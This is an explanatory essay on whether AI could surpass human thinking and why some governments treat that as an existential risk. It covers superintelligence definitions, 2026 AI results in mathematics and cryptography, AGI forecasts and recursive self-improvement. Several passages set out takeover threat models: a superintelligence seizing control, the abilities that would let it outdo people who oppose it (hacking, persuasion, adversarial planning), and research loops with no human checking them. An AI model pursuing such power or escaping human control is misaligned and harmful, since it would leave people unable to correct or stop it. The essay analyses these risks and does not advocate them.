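# Whether AI could exceed human cognitive capacity, and why some governments treat this as a threat to humanity's existence

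## What it would mean for a machine to exceed human thinking

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's existence rests on three claims. The first is that AI could come to think and decide better than people do. The second is that people could then lose control of it, meaning they could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The third is that this loss of control could kill everyone or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future, which researchers call an existential risk. Each claim could be true without the next. A machine could outthink its makers and still do as they ask, and people could lose control of a machine and survive. Some governments now treat some of these claims as a security problem, although most of the thinking behind them came from mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists.

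The systems at issue today are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one by training a very large neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict text and other data that people have produced, then training it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such a model can be used as a chatbot or as an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A chatbot affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, whereas an agent can act on the world directly.

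Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of thinking tasks people can do, at about human level. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all areas of thought. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A system can be well or badly aligned at any level of ability.

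### From a radio talk to a one-sentence warning

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

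The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper counts as the first full statement of the argument, though *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the mechanism to something Good wrote in 1959.

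Good both warned about such a machine and wanted it built. His abstract opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He thought the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that now looks like the main difficulty.

For decades, universities paid little attention to the idea that machines could exceed human thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, found that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, did most to change that with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and could take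 over the world in pursuit of its goals. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page gives the book's best-known analogy, that people's fate would come to depend on the machine just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) stated the premise behind the analogy, that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. The Oxford page also notes a limit to the comparison, which is that people can influence how the machine comes about, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans did.

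On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some commentators suspected the companies of seeking publicity or friendlier regulation. Others objected that talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing. The statement is good evidence that many of the people who build and study AI took the danger seriously, but it does not explain how the danger would arise, estimate its probability or mention superintelligence.

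### Better than whom?

Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. Other writers use a lower standard or a much higher one, so two people who predict "superhuman" AI may mean very different things.

The lowest standard in common use is the ability of an ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions. OpenAI's founding charter uses a test of economic work, surveys of experts ask about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and other researchers use ten domains of ability from a psychological theory of human cognition. A system can meet one definition and not another. *The economic alignment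 problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes models such as ChatGPT as having a "jagged" profile across the ten domains, excelling at reading, writing and mathematics but doing poorly at long-term memory storage. Such a model might do most of an accountant's work and still fail the ten-domain test.

A higher bar is the best human expert. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Chalmers distinguished three grades: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine that narrowly outperformed every living scientist would count as AI+ but fall far short of AI++.

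Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with a large organisation. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep raising the standard the system has to meet. Without this limit, the experts could even build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

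Finally, some people reserve the word for a machine that surpasses all of humanity put together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records this usage alongside the more modest one, which requires only surpassing the brightest minds. Very little of the argument about risk depends on a machine more capable than all of humanity. Humanity has never pooled its whole intelligence against one opponent, and a machine that set out to resist human control would face particular companies, security services and armies. A large organisation is therefore the most useful comparison for judging danger. Comparison with a single expert can mislead, because a system that beats any one expert may still lose to a competent institution.

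### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine can also exceed people in different ways. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

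The forms suit different work. Greater numbers help when people can split a task into parts and work on them at the same time. Greater speed helps with those tasks and with tasks where each step depends on the one before. Quality is the hardest to picture because it covers thoughts that people cannot in practice have at any speed, just as a dog cannot follow a proof however much time it has. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thought the forms differ much less in what they can do eventually than in what they can do directly, since each could be used to build the others.

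A worked example shows how far speed and numbers go on their own. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that matches a human expert, and each copy works ten times as fast as a person. Each copy does ten expert-years of work in a calendar year, so together they do

100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 expert-years a year.

No copy is cleverer than an expert, but together the copies do a million expert-years of work a year. If anything, that figure is low, because a full-time worker puts in about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and copies that never stop would do a little over four times as much. If Genewein and colleagues' imaginary organisation had 50,000 members, it would put in 500,000 expert-years over ten years. Even at the lower figure, the copies would match that in six months.

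More labour does not always produce proportionally more results, however. A chain of reasoning that would take one expert thirty years, with every step depending on the last, would still take the fastest copy three years, and the other 99,999 copies could not shorten it. Faster thinking also does not make experiments run faster. Copies of one system tend to share blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together, since human groups owe much of their strength to specialists who think differently from each other. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion counted significant scientific advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blamed poor organisation, while others replied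 that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count was informal and not available online, so it deserves little weight as a measurement, but on either explanation a million expert-years would yield much less than a million times what one expert-year yields.

Whether those 100,000 copies amount to a superintelligence is partly a matter of taste. Chalmers would say no, since he does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as separate events. Genewein and colleagues, however, find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would be a superintelligence. The label matters less than how much work the copies could do. A rival that could do an additional million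 expert-years of work each year would be formidable even if all its ideas were ones a good human expert might have had.

### Deciding well without being conscious

None of this requires the machine to feel anything. The ability in question is that of taking in a situation and choosing actions that achieve a goal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned that thought into a formula, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide. An agent's score is

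Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment that hands out rewards, and V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones. Nobody can compute K in general, and so nobody can work out the exact score of a real system. The formula is still useful as a definition, because it makes "decides better" mean "gets more of what it aims at, across more kinds of situation", with no reference to an inner life.

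Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his 2014 book as equally noncommittal about qualia, or how experiences feel from the inside. Some philosophers, most famously John Searle and Ned Block, object that a machine could copy all of a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute here by measuring intelligence entirely through behaviour. He argues that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness matters to how people ought to treat such machines, but it has little bearing on whether the machines could outmanoeuvre them.

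### Four test cases

A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any human but doesn't threaten anyone's position. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the term "savant" for such a system, which greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, and also counts a protein-folding predictor as one.

A chess engine belongs in the same category as the calculator, though it comes closer to exceeding human thinking because it makes decisions. It weighs moves against an opponent who is trying to beat it, and it does this better than any grandmaster. But its skill is limited to chess and doesn't carry over to running a business or writing a letter. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, for the same reason.

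A large company is a harder case because it can design an airliner, which no single person could do, so in one sense it already exceeds individual human thinking. Bostrom nevertheless ruled out companies and the scientific community in 1998, arguing that they are not intellects and perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The reading-group summary adds the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual would, but the company contributes no extra problem-solving at that moment because it has to do its thinking in advance. Excluding companies seems harder to justify under Bostrom's later category of collective superintelligence, which allows a group of smaller minds to qualify. Today's companies still don't qualify, because the group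 must vastly outstrip every *existing* cognitive system, and that includes companies.

The last case is a model that proves new theorems but fails at simple physical tasks such as stacking plates. AI can already prove new theorems. Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent work by AI include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The failure with plates counts against the model only if it is a failure of thinking. A clumsy robot hand would not count, just as paralysed arms do not make a mathematician worse at thinking. It would count if the model could not work out that a plate hanging over the edge of a table will fall. Even then, one gap would not necessarily disqualify the model, because the usual definitions require it to exceed humans in "virtually all" domains, not every one. *On the Unimportance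 of Superintelligence* illustrates this with an imaginary superintelligence that beats humans in 17 domains out of 20. The theorem prover does not qualify if mathematics is nearly all it does well, but it might if it also has a broad range of other abilities.

### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

If a machine can be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning, and the argument that builds on it would fail. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls his treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his book.

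Chalmers sets out the objection but does not accept its conclusion. Among humans, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Even if it is real, it describes humans, and the same abilities need not go together in a machine. How fast intelligence appears to grow also depends on the scale used. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some measure. That looks like an explosion, but on a logarithmic scale each machine gains one equal step over the last, which looks like steady progress. Without a reason to prefer one scale, talk of intelligence "exploding" or being "a hundred times greater" has no fixed meaning. The Legg–Hutter formula supplies a single scale, but it does so by averaging over every computable environment, most of which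 nobody cares about.

The best reply is to stop measuring intelligence on a single scale. Chalmers restates the argument in terms of specific capacities that can be compared between systems, such as programming or scientific reasoning. He points out that people care about an intelligence explosion because of what it might do to particular abilities, including "the capacity to do science" and the capacity to create weapons. Likewise, to be dangerous, a machine would have to be better than the people and organisations who would oppose it at the tasks that confer power: research, breaking into computer systems, persuasion, making money, and planning against an adversary. It would not have to be more intelligent overall, and could still be worse than people at tasks such as judging poetry.

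This reply answers the objection, but it requires defenders of the argument to support several claims about separate abilities, each with its own evidence, instead of one claim about intelligence. Chalmers himself warns that which capacities rise together is a substantive question, and that a given measure of intelligence may correlate much better with calculation than with wisdom. A system that is superb at hacking but poor at long-range planning might do great damage and still lose to humans. Tasks that confer power also require more than thought, such as fuel for an army or customers for a company.

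A machine could surpass its human opponents at dangerous tasks while failing every common test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a government that worries only once AGI arrives could miss the danger.

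## Whether AI can exceed human thinking, and how far it has

The argument that machines could surpass human thinking has three premises: human thought is a physical process, nothing known in physics limits thinking to the human level, and people will keep developing AI. It does not depend on any machine that exists today. If all three premises are true, machines that think better than people are possible and somebody will probably build one, though the premises don't establish when.

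The evidence for the first premise is that changes to the brain change thought. Anaesthetics stop it, a stroke can take away speech and leave arithmetic intact, and no experiment has found a step in thinking that happens outside the brain's chemistry and electricity. Chalmers infers that if engineers could reproduce the workings of a brain closely enough in a computer, the copy would behave as intelligently as the original. Nobody can do this for a human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, and the leading AI companies build their systems in a different way. The thought experiment shows only that human-level thinking in a machine would break no known law of nature.

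The obvious limits on human thinking are biological. Brain size is constrained because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at up to about 120 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, light in a fibre-optic cable travels over a million times faster than a nerve signal, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Speed and power do not make a computer think well, but a machine can use far more of both than a brain can. Physics and mathematics limit machines and brains alike, with constraints such as the speed of light and problems that no method can solve efficiently, but there is no reason to think that people have already reached those limits. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that humans are probably close to the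 least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation.

The third premise is a forecast about what people will do. Chalmers qualifies it with "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster or deliberate prevention could stop development. The premise does not require fast progress, because even slow progress would eventually pass the human level if nothing blocked it.

### Objections to the argument

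In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known case that thought is not computation. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so must be doing something that no rule-following computer can do. But the mathematician must first know that the rules are consistent, and people have no such guarantee about their own reasoning, which often contains mistakes. Penrose suspected that the ability to go beyond computation comes from quantum effects in neurons. If he were right, an ordinary computer could not think, but a machine that used the same physics still could.

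The objection also sets too high a standard for the machine. To surpass mathematicians, a computer only has to prove theorems they cannot, and nearly everything mathematicians prove follows from standard axioms that a computer can work with.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, moved the dispute from whether a computation is possible to how much time and memory it needs. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so a program with a stored reply for every possible conversation could in principle pass as human, but its table of replies would be too large to fit in the observable universe. Anyone who thinks that no program could pass as human in such a conversation therefore has to argue that the program would be too large or too slow.

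Some cognitive scientists argue that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a program that behaves like a human. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can sample as much human behaviour as they like and wants a program that matches it slightly better than chance. They proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no learning method can find such a program in a feasible time. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. Real human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the cases that make the problem hard. Experience supports his reply. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three artificial neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of adjustable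 numbers. The 2024 theorem also applies only to imitating human behaviour, so a machine that plans or proves theorems in an unhuman way could still outdo people.

A third objection accepts that superhuman machines are possible but doubts that today's methods lead to them. Frontier models learn mostly from human writing, so on this view they should at best reproduce what people already know. Go provided an early reason to doubt that. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself without any human games, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. Developers now also train language models partly by trial and error, on problems where a computer can check the answer.

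In a recent result, a language model went beyond its human sources. The problem asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between four and seven, until Aubrey de Grey ruled out four in 2018 with a network of 1,581 points. In 2026 an OpenAI model ruled out five. It proved that if any five-colouring existed, a better-behaved kind would exist too, and then that the better-behaved kind cannot exist. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model found a larger network by clever searching. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings for decades, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings. Human data gave the model the ideas it started from but did not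 limit what it could prove with them. The objection that such data limits a model still has some force in fields where human opinion is the only guide to whether an answer is good.

### Mathematics

In July 2025 the best models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems have known answers, so success at them did not show that AI could do research (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first solution of a fairly famous open problem by a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In August OpenAI solved ten more open problems with an unreleased model. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing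 at its public prices (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made headway on 9.3% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42%, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of computing available to paying ChatGPT customers, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including the failures, which a company can afford.

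The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This fixes how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate of it. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

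Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warned that if someone writes the theorem down wrongly, Lean might verify a different theorem from the one people had in mind. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, addressed this risk. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, then accepted the proof.

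The proof was joint work between Alpöge and Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so for now people know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why.

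Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another long-standing conjecture, VP≠VNP, within hours of each other. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products that take one number from each row and each column. In the determinant, half of the products carry a minus sign, which makes a fast method possible. The permanent has no minus signs, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short recipe of additions and multiplications can compute it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a recipe for a grid with n rows needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, which can be written as exp(k log n), but it is far below the roughly 2^n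 steps of the best known method. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

Individual successes could mislead if the companies had picked easy problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and about seventy times the earlier rate. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute-force search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The ranking measures attention, which is only a rough guide to importance. Still, it compares AI with the whole mathematical profession,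 a far more demanding standard than any single mathematician, and the result supports djbinder's description of AI as superhuman at solving open problems. People chose the problems and sometimes steered the work, so the finding does not extend to everything that mathematicians do.

### Computer science and cryptography

OpenAI's October release also included a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers and a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

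Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption on which researchers had built much of their understanding of hard problems. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches, each either on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether some setting satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce this to 2^(cn) for some c below 1, and the hypothesis held that c can never get arbitrarily close to zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

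2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm is eventually faster than 2^(cn) for every c. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) noted a more elementary one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Anthropic also published a refutation, and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

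But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is still 0.97 for a puzzle with a million switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The refutation changes what theorists believe about hard problems but doesn't speed up any program people run. It also doesn't affect van Rooij's theorem, which rests on a weaker assumption that has not been refuted. The harder question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly) remains open.

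A result in cryptography came closer to practical use. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the bits leaves 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one's data, but the AI had found a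 kind of flaw that specialists had looked for and missed.

### Programming and robots

The best models do much less well at ordinary programming when a person judges the result. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A change can work perfectly and still fail because it is clumsy or hard to maintain. Anthropic's systems help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest figure in the comparison the company published with the model in November. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so the score alone is not enough to rank the model above or below a competent programmer.

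Physical work is harder still for general-purpose models. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Models built for robots can do better at a narrow job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, also from November, reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

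### Why skill at checkable work may not carry over

Mathematics suits a system that often fails. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. With a reliable checker, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

A model that cannot tell good attempts from bad ones still has to submit one of the 300, and has only a 1% chance of being right. A checker helps just as much in training, because a developer can use it to reward correct answers automatically, millions of times.

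A model has much less to learn from in matters of judgement. It may take years to become clear whether a minister was right to accept a peace offer, and nobody can see what a refusal would have led to. Developers can ask people to rate a model's advice, but the model then learns what raters approve of, so the objection about human data still applies here.

Long projects are also difficult because small error rates compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. People and AI agents can repair their errors, but first they have to notice them. The length of the Riemann proof was manageable because a computer could check every line, but no computer can check a ten-year plan to turn round a failing company in the same way. Physical work is slow to learn because a robot can practise only as fast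 as objects move, and simulations leave things out.

Williams therefore accepts that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Their skill can also be uneven within mathematics. Before the 2026 results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told the research group Epoch AI that he thought it could stay uneven for a long time. OpenAI's success rate of under 10% in October fits his view, though its model still solved problems that everyone else had failed to solve.

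This distinction is only partly reassuring, because some of the tasks that confer power are easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and a trading strategy makes or loses money. AI should surpass humans at such tasks sooner than at diplomacy or military command. The evidence on hacking so far is mixed. An August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, found that AI accounted for most of the increase in reported flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. The acceleration was generally smaller for more severe flaws, and records of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly than records of known flaws.

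### Forecasts of AGI

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon, though they mean different things by it. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. For more than a decade, he had given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028.

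Demis Hassabis's standard is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects one within two to three years, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His date is later than Legg's, but the two are compatible because his standard is higher.

Both men have a commercial interest in making AGI sound close. But people without that interest have recently been far too cautious about mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also cites a panel of forecasters with strong track records who gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, would be solved by the end of 2026. In January Gasarch had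 expected the unique games conjecture to remain unresolved for another 10 to 20 years. These misses show that progress on checkable problems can be faster than experts expect. They are weaker evidence about AGI, which also requires the abilities that are hard to check.

Hassabis has proposed a test of one of those abilities. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But he still treated space as flat, and his prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight was half the correct value. The system would have to recognise that the existing theory needed replacing and work out what kind of theory could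 replace it. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was already a precise question, 167 years old, when Claude was given it. Success would be strong evidence that AI can find its own questions, provided the training data contained no later physics. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

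## Whether AI could speed up its own development

Forecasts of AGI depend partly on whether humans or machines will do the research. Good's intelligence explosion would begin once machines could do AI research themselves. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, and researchers have started to measure how much difference this makes.

### The feedback loop

Progress in AI comes from research as well as from bigger computers. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at physics, then designs an experiment, writes the code, trains a small test model and interprets the result. Useful findings go into the next large model. If an existing model can do some of this work, the findings come sooner, and the next model is better than it would have been. The new model can then do more of the research, so the model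 after that arrives sooner. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement.

Parts of this loop already operate. In July 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The same skills would help in building a more capable successor to Sol, though Luna is less capable than Sol.

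Improvement is recursive when a system gets better at making improvements. A program that tunes a model a thousand times by one fixed method may produce a much better model without getting any better at tuning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems improve the way they produce their next round of changes, but only in limited settings. Existing studies have not yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

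According to The Decoder, Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help, and said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. The company added that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage is hard to interpret because a simple count gives a small choice the same weight as a decision to abandon a line of research, so people may still set much of the direction.

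Even a small human share of the work limits the pace. Suppose half of a researcher's work is coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would then double the output and do no more. In general,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that still goes at human pace),

so a human share of 10% allows at most a tenfold speed-up. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more kinds of work. A loop with no people in it would have no such ceiling, but it would also have nobody checking the results.

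### When each round would come faster than the last

A simple model shows what decides whether the loop speeds up or dies down. Let A be AI capability, measured so that doubling it doubles the speed of research, and let R be all the research effort so far. The number r is how many times capability doubles when R doubles, so

A ∝ R^r.

To double capability once, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI that supplies the effort now works twice as fast, which halves the time. Each doubling takes

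2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months, so capability would mathematically become infinite. A real system would reach some limit first. When r is 1, there is no explosion, but ten doublings in a decade would still multiply capability by about a thousand. When r is 0.5, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the feedback loop dies out.

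Nobody knows the value of r for AI that does its own research. Past progress is only a rough guide, because people did most of that research and the supply of chips was growing at the same time. The value may also change over time. If researchers find the easy improvements first, a loop could start with r at 2, go through several quick doublings and then slow down.

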